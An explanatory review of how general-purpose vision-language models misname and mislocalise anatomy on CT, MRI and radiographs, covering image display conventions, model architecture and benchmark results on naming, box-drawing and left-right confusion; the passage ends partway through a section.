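# Confident misidentification of anatomy on medical scans by general-purpose AI models

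## How scans are displayed and how general-purpose models read them

General-purpose vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text and answer in text. GPT, Gemini and Claude are the best known. They can name the bones, organs and vessels on a medical scan in the vocabulary of a radiology report, but some of those names are wrong. Anatomical misidentification means giving a structure the wrong name, position, number or side, regardless of any diagnosis.

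Sivri, Ozden and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy*, gave ChatGPT-5 Plus a wrist radiograph with numbered bones. Two of the numbers marked the trapezoid and the capitate, which are in the row of small bones next to the palm. The model used correct Latin terms but named the scaphoid and the lunate, which are in the row next to the forearm and come first when students recite the wrist bones in order. The required answer format was a list of numbers and names, with no place to express doubt.

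Misidentifying anatomy is a different error from missing a disease. A model may correctly detect a fracture but wrongly place it in the lunate, and clinicians use the location to plan the next scan or operation. The error can also occur on a healthy person's scan, so a test that scores only diagnoses may not detect it. The name of a paired organ includes its side. Laterality is whether a structure or finding is on the patient's left or right, and a side swap is an answer that names or marks the left when the right is correct, or the reverse.

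### Slices, volumes and grey levels

A radiograph is a kind of shadow picture, made by passing X-rays through the body onto a detector. Everything along a ray's path adds to the same pixel, so the ribs, heart and spine overlap in the image. Computed tomography (CT) sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer works out how strongly each small block of tissue absorbs them. The result is a volume, which people read as a stack of slices. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) also produces slices and volumes, but from radio signals that hydrogen nuclei give off in a strong magnetic field. It separates soft tissues well, though the same organ can look bright under one scanner setting and dark under another.

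Endoscopic images are colour pictures from a camera inside the body. They have no standard orientation because the surgeon turns the camera at will. *Systematic Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Artificial Intelligence* (Rau, Endo and colleagues, 2025) lists glossy textures, blood, smoke and uneven lighting as further difficulties.

Three planes describe how a slice cuts the body. An axial slice divides top from bottom, a coronal slice divides front from back, and a sagittal slice divides left from right. Axial and coronal slices, like frontal radiographs, show both the left and right sides of the body, so a reader can mistake one side for the other.

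CT densities come in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. Dense bone can exceed 1,000. An ordinary picture file has 256 grey levels, so someone has to decide which densities get them. Radiologists call this windowing, and two numbers define the window, a level *L* at its centre and a width *W*:

grey = 255 × (HU − (*L* − *W*/2)) / *W*

Everything below the window turns black and everything above it turns white. A common soft-tissue window has *L* = 40 and *W* = 400, so it runs from −160 to 240 HU. A liver at 60 HU gets grey level 140 and a spleen at 50 HU gets 134. In a window 2,000 HU wide, as one might use for bone, the two organs differ by about one grey level. Lung, at roughly −800 HU, is black in the soft-tissue window, and adjusting the exported picture later cannot recover its detail.

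Radiographs go through a similar reduction. Their original files typically hold 12 bits per pixel, or 4,096 grey levels, according to *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning*. *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset* describes reading the window settings from each file and rescaling the image to 256 levels before saving it as an ordinary picture.

### The patient's right and the viewer's right

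Radiologists view an axial slice as if from the feet of a patient lying face up, so the patient's right appears on the viewer's left. This is called the radiological convention. NIPY's *Radiological vs neurological conventions*, a guide from a community of neuroimaging programmers, contrasts it with the neurological convention, which shows the slice from the top of the head and puts the patient's right on the viewer's right.

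On a standard axial CT slice through the upper abdomen, the liver fills much of the left half of the picture, the stomach and spleen are in the right half, and the spine is at the bottom. The liver is on the patient's right, so the question "Is the liver to the right of the stomach?" has two correct answers, yes in the patient's frame and no in the viewer's. Radiology reports use the patient's frame, but a question to a model may not specify one, and the image doesn't show which is meant. *MedGround* (2026) uses a VLM to check labels on chest radiographs, and its prompt states the left-right convention because the model may otherwise reject correct labels that mention a side.

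Flipping or turning the picture changes where the liver appears and, of course, leaves the patient as before:

| Display of the same slice | Liver appears on the viewer's | Spine appears at the | Patient's right is on the viewer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | left | bottom | left |
| Mirrored left to right | right | bottom | right |
| Rotated by 180 degrees | right | top | right |
| Mirrored, then rotated by 180 degrees | left | top | left |

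A trained reader will notice when a slice has been rotated by 180 degrees, because the spine is at the top, and can correct it by turning the image back. Mirroring is harder to identify because the spine stays at the bottom and the image still looks upright. A mirrored slice shows the liver on the viewer's right, but so does an unmirrored slice from a patient with situs inversus, a rare condition in which the organs lie in mirror image. Nobody can tell the two cases apart from the arrangement of the organs alone.

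The scan file contains the information needed to tell the patient's left from right. Hospitals store scans in the DICOM format, which combines the pixels with a header of structured data. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2024c* (2024), the part of the standard that defines these data, locates each slice on axes fixed to the patient: *x* increases toward the patient's left, *y* toward the back and *z* toward the head. One header field gives the position of the upper left pixel in millimetres, and another gives the directions in which the rows and columns run. Suppose that pixel has *x* = −180 mm, pixels are 0.7 mm apart, and the rows run straight toward the patient's left. The pixel at column index 100 then has *x* = −180 + 100 × 0.7 = −110 mm, which is 110 mm to the patient's right of the origin, however the screen displays the slice. On a typical abdominal slice, that pixel may well show liver.

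Viewing software turns these fields into letters at the edges of the image, such as R and L for right and left, or A and P for anterior and posterior. According to Weasis' *Image orientation*, this open-source viewer recomputes the letters for CT and MRI whenever the user flips or rotates the image. It does not update them after the user rotates a radiograph, so a screenshot taken then can show the wrong letter. Many radiographs also show a metal R or L that the radiographer placed beside the patient. This marker is part of the picture, so it remains after any export unless someone crops it out.

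Converting a DICOM file to JPEG or PNG permanently removes the header information, as *Automatic classification of medical image modality and anatomical location* notes. It also removes the physical scale and the ability to choose another window. Exporting a single slice discards the neighbouring slices, which radiologists depend on to identify structures. A round grey dot may be a vessel, a lymph node or a loop of bowel, and radiologists can usually tell which by scrolling up and down.

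Researchers who test VLMs generally work with such stripped images. In *Revolution or risk?*, Huppertz, Siepmann and colleagues (2024) removed all DICOM tags and saved single images as PNG files of 512 × 512 pixels. Keeping the metadata in the image files would not have helped much with current products, since OpenAI and Anthropic (in its *Vision* guide) both state that their models do not process it.

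### From pixels to words

A VLM starts by cutting the picture into square patches. Claude models use patches of 28 × 28 pixels, and OpenAI's recent models use 32 × 32. A CT slice of 512 × 512 pixels therefore becomes 361 patches for Claude and 256 for GPT-6 Astra. At 0.7 mm per pixel, each patch covers a square about two centimetres across. A ureter is only a few millimetres wide, so a patch that contains one also contains some of what surrounds it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes patch size as a trade-off, since smaller patches keep finer detail but require more computation.

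General-purpose models also limit how much detail they process from large images. Anthropic limits Claude 4.7 and later models to 4,784 patches per image, so a radiograph of 3,000 × 2,500 pixels would lose about half its pixels before the model processed it. GPT-6 Astra processes the same image at full size by default, but keeps only about a third of the pixels at the setting OpenAI labels "high". For Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, Google's *Media resolution* guide gives a budget of about 1,120 tokens (the units of input that a language model processes) per image by default, and 280 at the low setting. The same model may therefore process the same scan at different resolutions, depending on the settings.

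The developers of these products document little beyond this point, and the later steps are known mainly from open models. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns each patch into a vector, a list of a thousand or so numbers. The encoder also receives a code for where the patch sits in the grid. A second and smaller network, the connector, converts these vectors into the form that the language model accepts, and often reduces their number. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole chain as one formula:

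VLM(*x*, *σ*) = LM(FLAT(CONN(*ψ*(*x*)), *φ*(*σ*)))

Here *x* is the image, *ψ* is the vision encoder, and CONN is the connector. The user's text is *σ*, and *φ* turns it into vectors. FLAT puts both sets of vectors into one sequence, and LM is the language model, which predicts the next token.

The connector is an obvious place where detail could be lost. Among the open models that Li and colleagues examined, LLaVA passes on all 576 of its patch vectors, Qwen2.5-VL merges each group of four neighbours, leaving 144, and Idefics2 compresses the 576 into 64. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says the newer Qwen3-VL also merges two-by-two groups. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 vectors. Two thin structures that run side by side can end up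 in one vector. A vector can hold more than one fact, so the difference between them may survive merging, but the language model cannot recover lost detail from the original pixels.

Position errors can also arise from how the language model receives the image. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the vectors as entering its input like the embedding of any other token, and the model has to recover "left of" from the position codes. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) argues that open models such as LLaVA treat an image largely as a bag of tokens, whose order has little effect on the answer, though this is probably too strong for newer models. According to *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026), changing only the position codes in the vision encoder reverses most left-right answers from several Qwen and InternVL models, so position does affect their answers. In most of their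 remaining errors, the model gives the same relation whichever of the two objects the question is about.

In the last step, which produces the text, the language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats. Training on large amounts of text, including medical text, has made phrases such as "the structure indicated is the" highly probable, followed by the name of a bone or vessel. The sentence reads equally well with "capitate" or "lunate" at the end. Halting speech is often a sign that a student is guessing, because the student must both identify the bone and put the answer into words. But a language model can write a fluent sentence whether or not the image vectors contained enough information to identify the bone, so its fluency is no evidence either way.

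Huppertz and colleagues point out that a confidence score in a model's answer is itself a string of probable next tokens, distinct from the probabilities inside the model. Researchers have to test whether the score tracks accuracy. A confident error is a wrong answer given with high stated confidence or with no expression of doubt, and each group of researchers sets its own cut-off for high confidence.

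### Anatomical priors and three kinds of system

When the image vectors are vague, a model has to rely on its anatomical prior, the typical anatomy it defaults to before it uses the image, such as a liver on the right, two kidneys and five fingers on a hand. These defaults are usually correct. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) puts the frequency of horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined at their lower ends, at roughly 1 person in 500, and that of situs inversus at about 1 in 10,000. A model that ignored the image and always answered "two separate kidneys" would therefore miss a horseshoe kidney in only about 1 patient in 500.

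Doctors rely on the same expectations. But when a model correctly places the liver to the right of the stomach in a typical patient, the answer alone does not show whether it came from the image or from memory. Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Your other Left!*, test this by rotating and flipping CT slices, and Mayer and colleagues test it with atypical anatomy. Both groups find models that answer from expected anatomy rather than from the image. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the language component, whereas Mayer and colleagues suspect that the vision encoder also contributes, by representing unusual anatomy much like typical anatomy.

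Medical adaptations of general-purpose models share these mechanisms. Developers make these adaptations by training an existing VLM further on medical images and text. Google's Med-Gemini, for example, builds on Gemini, and its MedGemma 4B has the same architecture as the general-purpose Gemma 3 4B. The further training changes the model's knowledge and which answers it is likely to give, but the model still produces those answers by predicting tokens.

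Segmentation systems outline structures pixel by pixel, or block by block in a volume, and return a map instead of a sentence. TotalSegmentator, which Wolf and colleagues used to locate the organs in their slices, marks 117 structures on CT. It can work on the full volume, with the original densities and orientation data intact. It can be wrong, but a radiologist can compare its outline with the organ underneath. Its list of structures is fixed, and it cannot answer questions. Other segmentation models, such as SAM2 and MedSAM, outline whatever region a user points to but do not name it.

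OpenAI calls its models unsuitable for interpreting specialised medical images such as CT scans, and Anthropic states that Claude is not designed to interpret complex diagnostic scans such as CT or MRI, but the models will usually still answer questions about these scans. Both companies also warn that their models can make mistakes on rotated images.

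## Naming structures and marking where they lie

To test whether a model can identify anatomy, researchers either mark a place on an image and ask the model to name the structure there, or name a structure and ask the model to mark where it lies, which they call localisation. Both tasks are harder than saying which part of the body an image shows.

### Naming the body region

In *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis*, Brin, Sorin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted images, on this easier task. They chose 230 images from one week in a hospital emergency room, all from cases clear enough for a first-year radiology resident. They asked GPT-4V for the type of image, the body region and any disease. It named the region correctly on all 52 radiographs, 98 of 101 CT images (97%) and 39 of 64 ultrasound images (60.9%). These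 figures exclude another 13 images, for which it gave no region.

The 100% on radiographs is weak evidence because every radiograph showed a chest, so a program that always answered "chest" would have scored the same. The CT images showed the head, the spine, or the abdomen and pelvis, which look very different from one another. The model did poorly on the ultrasound images, which showed kidneys, testicles and the upper right abdomen. It recognised the testicles in only 1 of 15 images. On an image of a right kidney swollen with urine, it gave the region as the pelvis and the disease as gallstones.

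Naming a region is easier than naming a structure because much more of the image contains relevant evidence. On a chest radiograph, hundreds of patches showing the ribs, heart and diaphragm help identify the region, and there are only a dozen or so regions to choose from. Naming a single wrist bone depends on a handful of patches. The most likely wrong answers are the neighboring bones, which are about the same size and brightness, and the model also has to work out which bone the label refers to. Most of the advantage of naming regions disappears on ultrasound, where the image shows a small wedge of tissue with no outline of the body around it.

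### Naming numbered structures on radiographs

Sivri and colleagues tested the models on 30 radiographs, including the wrist on which ChatGPT-5 Plus named the scaphoid and the lunate, but no CT or MRI scans. They numbered 196 structures in nine body regions and gave each model two copies of every image, one plain and one with the structures coloured and numbered. The model had to give the standard Latin name for each number. Two anatomists scored each answer 0 if wrong, 1 if partly right and 2 if correct, and a third settled disagreements.

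Sivri and colleagues tested each model in a normal mode and in a thinking mode, in which it works through intermediate steps before answering. They repeated the test two weeks later to see whether the scores stayed consistent. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 when two sets of scores match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance.

| Model | Accuracy, normal mode | Accuracy, thinking mode | Agreement after two weeks, normal mode | Agreement after two weeks, thinking mode |
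|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.7% | 85.7% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ChatGPT-5 Plus | 60.7% | 77.6% | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| SuperGrok 4 | 47.4% | 49.5% | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Only ChatGPT-5 Plus clearly gained from thinking mode. The other two models' gains are small enough to be due to chance, as is Gemini's remaining lead over ChatGPT-5 Plus when both use thinking mode. Longer reasoning does not always help. *Sage-Med* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compares four pairs of open Qwen3-VL models. The models in each pair have the same size and underlying network, but one answers directly and the other reasons first. The reasoning versions did better on medical knowledge and worse on most kinds of image understanding.

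The models also differed in how well their answers agreed between sessions. SuperGrok 4 was wrong about half the time, and two weeks later it failed on almost exactly the same structures, so a student who asked again about one of them would rarely have got the right name. ChatGPT-5 Plus was less stable, particularly in thinking mode. It could name a structure correctly in one session and wrongly in the next, with nothing in the answer to indicate the change.

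Accuracy also depended heavily on the part of the body. Averaged over the models, it was lowest in the neck (45.1%), the shoulder (51.5%) and the hand (52.1%), and highest in the knee (88.9%). This roughly fits the idea that errors arise because neighbouring structures look alike and their shadows overlap, since the knee has few bones and they differ greatly in size. Gemini 2.5 Pro named every structure correctly in the abdomen and the lower spine.

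Sivri and colleagues read 347 wrong answers and found two patterns. In 4 of 24 hand and wrist questions, models recited the wrist bones in textbook order. In 5 of 26 wrong answers on the skull and face, they named a bone when the number marked an air space. For example, models tended to answer "frontal bone" when asked about the frontal sinus, a cavity inside the forehead. The second error is milder, and the anatomists gave it partial credit, because the prompt asked only for the "anatomical structure" and the sinus lies within that bone.

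It is hard to say how common such patterns are. Sivri and colleagues also write that systematic errors made up over 70% of wrong answers in the wrist and sinuses, which is hard to reconcile with the counts above. They report that thinking mode cut the recited sequences of ChatGPT-5 Plus by about 40%, but that figure is based on a handful of answers. They did not test students or doctors on the 196 questions, so there is no human score for comparison.

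### Drawing a box around a named structure

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite task, locating a named structure, in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* Here, "grounding" means localisation and "VQA" means visual question answering. The researchers wrote 418 requests such as "Locate the liver" for images from SLAKE, a public collection of radiology images in which people have drawn boxes around the organs. The prompt gave the image's width and height and asked for the coordinates of two opposite corners of a box. They ran the GPT and Gemini models in July 2026.

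The usual score for such a box is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the model's box with the correct one:

IoU = area that both boxes share / total area that the two boxes cover

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Suppose both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and the model's box is 60 pixels too far to the right. They share a strip of 40 by 100 pixels, or 4,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 4,000 = 16,000 pixels, so the IoU is 4,000 / 16,000 = 0.25. Researchers often count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, which in this example allows a shift of at most 33 pixels. A correctly centred box that is twice as wide and twice as tall as it should be also scores 0.25.

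The next table gives the results and the side swaps that Chen and colleagues counted on 56 requests that named a side, such as "Left Kidney". For comparison, they also scored a fixed box in the centre of every image, which requires no knowledge of anatomy.

| Model | Mean IoU | Boxes with IoU of 0.5 or more | Side swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.24 | 17.9% | 0 of 56 (0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.20 | 18.2% | 18 of 56 (32.1%) |
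| GPT-5.1 | 0.16 | 6.9% | 42 of 56 (75.0%) |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 0.13 | 4.3% | 41 of 56 (73.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.11 | 3.6% | 3 of 56 (5.4%) |
| Fixed central box | 0.10 | 2.6% | not applicable |

Chen and colleagues conclude that every model they tested did no better or barely better than the fixed box. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro but too harsh on GPT-5.5, which had more than twice the fixed box's mean overlap and reached 0.5 about seven times as often, although more than four in five of its boxes still fell below 0.5. Two small models trained for medicine, Lingshu-7B and MedGemma-4B, did worse than the fixed box, with mean overlaps of 0.07 and 0.05. The GPT and Gemini models returned a usable box for at least 99% of requests, so formatting errors don't explain their poor results.

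GPT-5.5 did similarly on other images. In *LocAnyMed* (2026), its F1 score, which falls with both missed and extra boxes, was about 30% at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and under 1% at 0.95. Its boxes were sometimes in the right area but almost never tight. A specialised model scored 86% at the 0.5 threshold on the same data, but on a second group of datasets it fell to 34%, while GPT-5.5 scored 29%.

Training can improve localisation considerably. Chen and colleagues took Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model with a mean IoU of 0.11, and trained it further on medical questions, with correct boxes in about 15% of the examples. It then reached 0.36 on images not in its training data, well above GPT-5.5. They also trained a version on shuffled boxes that no longer matched the organs. This version returned a well-formed box for all 418 requests, but its mean IoU was 0.02, so a well-formed box is not evidence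 that the model has found the organ.

### The right side and the wrong box

Chen and colleagues counted a side swap when the centres of the model's box and the correct box lay in opposite halves of the image. They compared both boxes on the same image, so the count does not depend on the image's display convention.

A model that picked a side at random would swap left and right about half the time. GPT-5.1 swapped them three times in four, which suggests that it usually told the two sides apart and then chose the wrong one. A likely reason is that it read "left kidney" as the kidney on the viewer's left instead of the patient's. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, stating the radiological convention in the prompt might prevent many of the swaps, but the model would still make them for users who did not include it.

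The rates vary too much between models for a single figure to be useful, and newer models do not always have lower rates. Gemini 3 Flash is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro but swapped sides about six times as often. GPT-5.5 had a rate of zero, which is a good result, but it was tested on only 56 requests, so its true rate could be as high as about 5%.

GPT-5.5 could choose the right side every time and still have a mean IoU of 0.24 because a high IoU requires much more precision than avoiding a side swap. A model avoids a side swap if the centre of its box falls in the correct half of the image. If a left kidney measures 80 by 100 pixels and a model draws a box of 180 by 180 pixels on the correct side with the whole kidney inside it, the IoU is only 8,000 / 32,400, or about 0.25.

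Oversized boxes like this were a common error, and they lowered scores most on small targets. When Chen and colleagues sorted the requests by the size of the correct box, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.44 on the quarter with the largest boxes and 0.06 on the quarter with the smallest. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, with a smaller drop from 0.19 to 0.10.

A low IoU is weaker evidence of anatomical misidentification than a side swap, because it can come from a loose box around the correct kidney, which would still lead a reader to the correct organ. A tight box around the other kidney is an anatomical error. The mean IoU combines both cases with boxes placed on a different organ altogether.

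### Answering from a cropped image

Making a model find the organ before answering questions about it can lower its accuracy. Chen and colleagues had models draw a box around the organ, used software to cut away everything outside it, and then had the models answer from what was left. On SLAKE questions with a yes-or-no or one-word answer, the accuracy of GPT-5.5 fell from 80.1% with the full image to 70.6% with the cropped one. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 75.1% to 63.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 70.0% to 61.6%, while GPT-5.1 rose slightly, from 58.1% to 59.3%.

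Bad boxes could explain the losses, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the correct boxes from SLAKE, on 589 questions about particular organs and abnormalities:

| Model | Accuracy with the full image | Accuracy with a crop to the correct box |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.9% | 59.9% |

All four models did worse with a perfect crop than with the full image. Chen and colleagues think the crop removes context that the models need. A kidney cut out of its slice, for example, no longer shows which side of the body it came from. They acknowledge that the models might instead have done worse because the crops were smaller and less familiar.

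Either way, the answers got worse because of the cropping. The experiment does not show that a model answers worse merely because it has to draw a box, since Chen and colleagues never had a model draw one and then answer from the whole image. Some evidence suggests that a box helps if the rest of the image stays visible. *CT-Bench* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave older models, among them GPT-4V and an early Gemini, multiple-choice questions about lesions on CT. A box drawn on the slice improved accuracy on most types of question, especially for Gemini. But that box came from the dataset and showed the model which lesion the question was about, so part of the gain is unsurprising.

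### Finding a lesion in a whole scan

In all of these tests, a person had already chosen the image. In practice, someone has to find the right slice among a hundred or more. In *ABRA*, Maksudov, Curran and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, control of a radiology viewer. The models could open slices, change the window and place marks.

In 90 of the tasks, the model received an earlier and a later chest CT of the same patient. It had to find one new lesion on the later scan and submit the slice and a point marking the lesion. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, chose the correct slice in 3.3% of tasks, and six of the ten models never did. No model placed a point within 20 pixels of the lesion on the correct slice.

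The scoring was strict, because a lesion can extend over several slices and only one of them counted as correct. But near misses do not explain the result. Depending on the model, the median answer was 31 to 67 slices from the correct one and 13 to 18 centimetres from the lesion, about half the width of an adult chest.

A model can fail to find a lesion because it never opens the right slice, or because it opens the slice and doesn't notice the lesion. Another group of tasks in ABRA removes most of the first problem by giving the model the slice number and asking it to outline a lung nodule there. Most models then went to the correct slice nearly every time, but their outlines were still far off. A typical nodule was about 12 pixels across, while the median distance from the centre of the nodule was 34 pixels for Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on this measure, and 116 pixels for Claude Sonnet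 4.6.

Maksudov and colleagues also ran a version in which a simulated detector supplied the correct outline and the model only had to place it. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.69 to 1.00, compared with 0 to 0.25 when the models had to rely on the image. The models could operate the viewer but could not detect the nodule.

These failures to find a lesion are weak evidence of whether the models would misname anatomy, because the tasks never required them to name a lobe or a vessel. Knowing where structures usually lie also helps much less with a lesion, since a nodule can be anywhere in the lungs or absent. A model could name every lobe correctly and still miss the nodule, or find the nodule but place it in the wrong lobe.

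The second kind of error does occur. Zhu and colleagues show a CT image with a lesion in the lower lobe of the left lung, which Gemini and LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM, both placed in the right lung. Brin and colleagues report that GPT-4V correctly identified cloudy areas on a chest radiograph but placed them only in the right lung when they were in both. These answers would have passed a test that scored only whether the model detected the abnormality. They are single examples from older models, so they don't show how often the error occurs.

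### GPT-6, Claude Fable and Gemini 4

The naming and box-drawing tests used models that are no longer the newest, and OpenAI's newer models are much better, at least at localisation. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested six general-purpose models in September 2026. On locating structures in three-dimensional scans, GPT-6 Astra had a mean IoU of 0.74, compared with 0.38 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. M3D-LaMed, a model built for such scans, had 0.59. In one example, GPT-6 Astra correctly located the pancreas on an abdominal CT in all three planes.

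The models ranked in the same order on chest radiographs, where the boxes mark signs of disease and so test anatomy less directly. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.5 out of 100, Claude Fable 5 scored 35.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 35.0, with a box counted as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5. Here a specialised model, RadVLM, was still well ahead with 81.8.

*Sage-Med* reports an even larger gap on MedSG-Bench, another test of drawing boxes on medical images. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 64.25%, while the average over 68 models was 5.56% and the best medical VLM in the comparison reached 5.65%. These scores cannot be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 0.24 on SLAKE, because the images, prompts and scoring differ. Still, that 0.24 is not a fair measure of OpenAI's current models, and the results for Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not support assuming that other companies' models have improved as much.

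*Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning (2026)* covers a related skill, judging whether two overlaid medical images line up. On real cases, always answering "misaligned" would have scored 75%. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% to 90% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 75% to 85%, depending on how the images were displayed and whether the prompt included examples.

A model that marks structures more accurately does not necessarily name them more accurately. Rasheed and colleagues found that models could locate cell nuclei on microscope slides but still struggle to identify their type. GPT-6 Astra scored 23.8 on this kind of task, compared with 57.1 for a specialised model.

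Nobody appears to have published a test in which GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 had to name numbered structures on a scan, so it is unknown whether the same gap exists for organs and bones. There are also no published figures on how often these models confuse left and right. Gemini 4 seems to have no published box-drawing score either.

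## Relative positions of organs on rotated and mirrored CT slices

A model that draws its box on the wrong side may have misread the image or confused the patient's left with the viewer's. Wolf and colleagues, based mainly at Ulm University, tried to separate these causes with a benchmark called Medical Imaging Relative Positioning (MIRP). Each item pairs one slice of an abdominal CT scan with a yes-or-no question about two structures, such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" The researchers randomly rotated and mirrored the slices so that a model could not score well just by relying on where organs usually lie.

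### How the benchmark works

Wolf and colleagues ran TotalSegmentator on CT volumes from two public collections to outline the organs, bones, muscles and vessels. They exported axial slices as PNG files in a soft-tissue window and kept the 4,878 that had at least two outlined structures. For each slice, software picked two structures at random. Each had to appear only once on the slice and be large enough to carry a mark, and the two had to be at least 50 pixels apart. They determined the correct answer by comparing the centres of mass of the two outlines, and half of the correct answers were yes.

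*MIRP Your Other Left*, the online description of the dataset, includes one complete item. The question is "Is the left kidney below the inferior vena cava?" The inferior vena cava is the large vein that returns blood from the lower body to the heart. The kidney's centre is at *x* = 347, *y* = 214, and the vein's is at *x* = 231, *y* = 290. Since *y* is measured down from the top of the picture, the kidney is 76 pixels above the vein and the correct answer is no. This slice is mirrored and then rotated by 180 degrees. On the standard display, the kidney would be below the vein because it lies further back in the body, and the answer would be yes.

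A CT slice can be displayed in eight ways, because it can have any of four rotations, with or without mirroring. In two of these displays the patient's right is on the viewer's left, and in two it is on the viewer's right. The other four turn the slice by a quarter, so the front and back of the body take the place of left and right, in one direction for two displays and in the opposite direction for the other two. For any two organs, the first is therefore to the right of the second in the picture in exactly four of the eight displays. A model that ignores the image and always gives the textbook answer will be right half the time.

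Wolf and colleagues tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and three smaller open models: Mistral's Pixtral, Meta's Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek's Janus Pro. The prompt described the image as an axial abdominal CT slice and asked for a single character, 1 for yes or 0 for no. It also included the instruction "Ignore anatomical correctness; focus solely on what the image shows." The researchers ran every experiment three times and averaged the results.

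### Adding marks and removing names

The first test used plain slices. The second added marks at the centres of mass of the two structures, using numbers, letters, or a red and a blue dot. The third kept the marks but left the organ names out of the question. The last showed only the marks on a white background, with 100 images for each type of mark.

| Image | Example of a question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
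| Plain CT slice | Is the left kidney below the stomach? | About 50% for all four models |
| Slice with marks | Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)? | About 51% to 60%, using each model's best type of mark |
| Slice with marks | Is the letter A below the letter B? | Over 85% for GPT-4o with letters, over 75% for Pixtral with dots |
| White image with marks | Is the number 1 above the number 2? | Similar to the row above for GPT-4o, higher for Pixtral with dots, still poor for Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro |

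The second and third rows are the most informative to compare. In both, the model could answer correctly by comparing the positions of two marks. Only the wording differed, and GPT-4o did far better when the question contained no organ names. So it could read the positions of the marks, but the names led it to answer in some other way.

The high score in the third row doesn't show that GPT-4o could find a kidney, because a model can answer a question about the letters A and B without recognising any organ on the scan. On a plain slice, it has to find both organs first, and MIRP doesn't test that step on its own.

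Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro improved somewhat when the organ names were removed, but they did poorly even on white images with no anatomy, where they couldn't reliably tell which of two dots was higher. That weakness would cause errors on organs too, so their mistakes on CT slices can be explained without anatomical priors.

### Scoring the same answers twice

Wolf and colleagues then returned to the plain slices and scored each model's answers to the left-right questions twice, once against the picture as displayed and once against standard anatomy in the patient's frame. They left out the questions about above and below, since "above" in anatomy could mean nearer the head or nearer the front.

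Suppose the question about the kidney and vein from the dataset had been "Is the left kidney to the left of the inferior vena cava?" On the displayed slice, the kidney is to the viewer's right of the vein (horizontal position 347 versus 231), so the answer based on the picture is no. In standard anatomy, the left kidney is to the patient's left of the vein, so the answer is yes. An answer of yes is therefore wrong when scored against the picture and right when scored against standard anatomy.

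When the same slice is mirrored but not rotated, the kidney moves to the viewer's left of the vein, and the answer is yes on both scorings. This display can't show whether a model used the picture or its memory, because both give the same answer. They always give different answers on the standard display and on one that is both mirrored and rotated by 180 degrees. After a quarter turn, they give the same answer half the time.

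| Model | Left-right accuracy against the picture | Left-right accuracy against standard anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 75.7% |
| Pixtral | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| Janus Pro | 49.0% | 49.3% |

About three quarters of GPT-4o's answers matched textbook anatomy, although its accuracy against the image was at chance. Wolf and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and Pixtral rely more on learned anatomy than on the image. The evidence is much stronger for GPT-4o than for Pixtral, whose answers matched textbook anatomy only slightly more often than chance. Wolf and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as at chance on both scorings. That is probably slightly wrong, though the effect is small. If about half of the 4,878 questions were about left and right, 54.7% is more than four standard errors above 50%.

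Looking at the displays separately, Wolf and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Pixtral scored above chance on the two where the picture's left and right match the patient's, and at chance on the other six. Some of those six must have been below chance, because accuracy well above 50% on two displays and 50% on the rest would have put the average well above 50%, and it was not.

We would also expect this from a model that answers from memory. If the display had no effect on GPT-4o's answers, they would match the picture 75.7% of the time on the two matching displays, 24.3% on the two opposite ones and 50% on the four quarter turns. The average is 50%, close to the 50.6% that Wolf and colleagues measured.

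### The patient's left or the viewer's left

A model could also score 75.7% by correctly identifying both organs in the slice and then answering in the patient's frame of reference. In a patient with typical anatomy, this gives the same answers as relying on memorized textbook anatomy.

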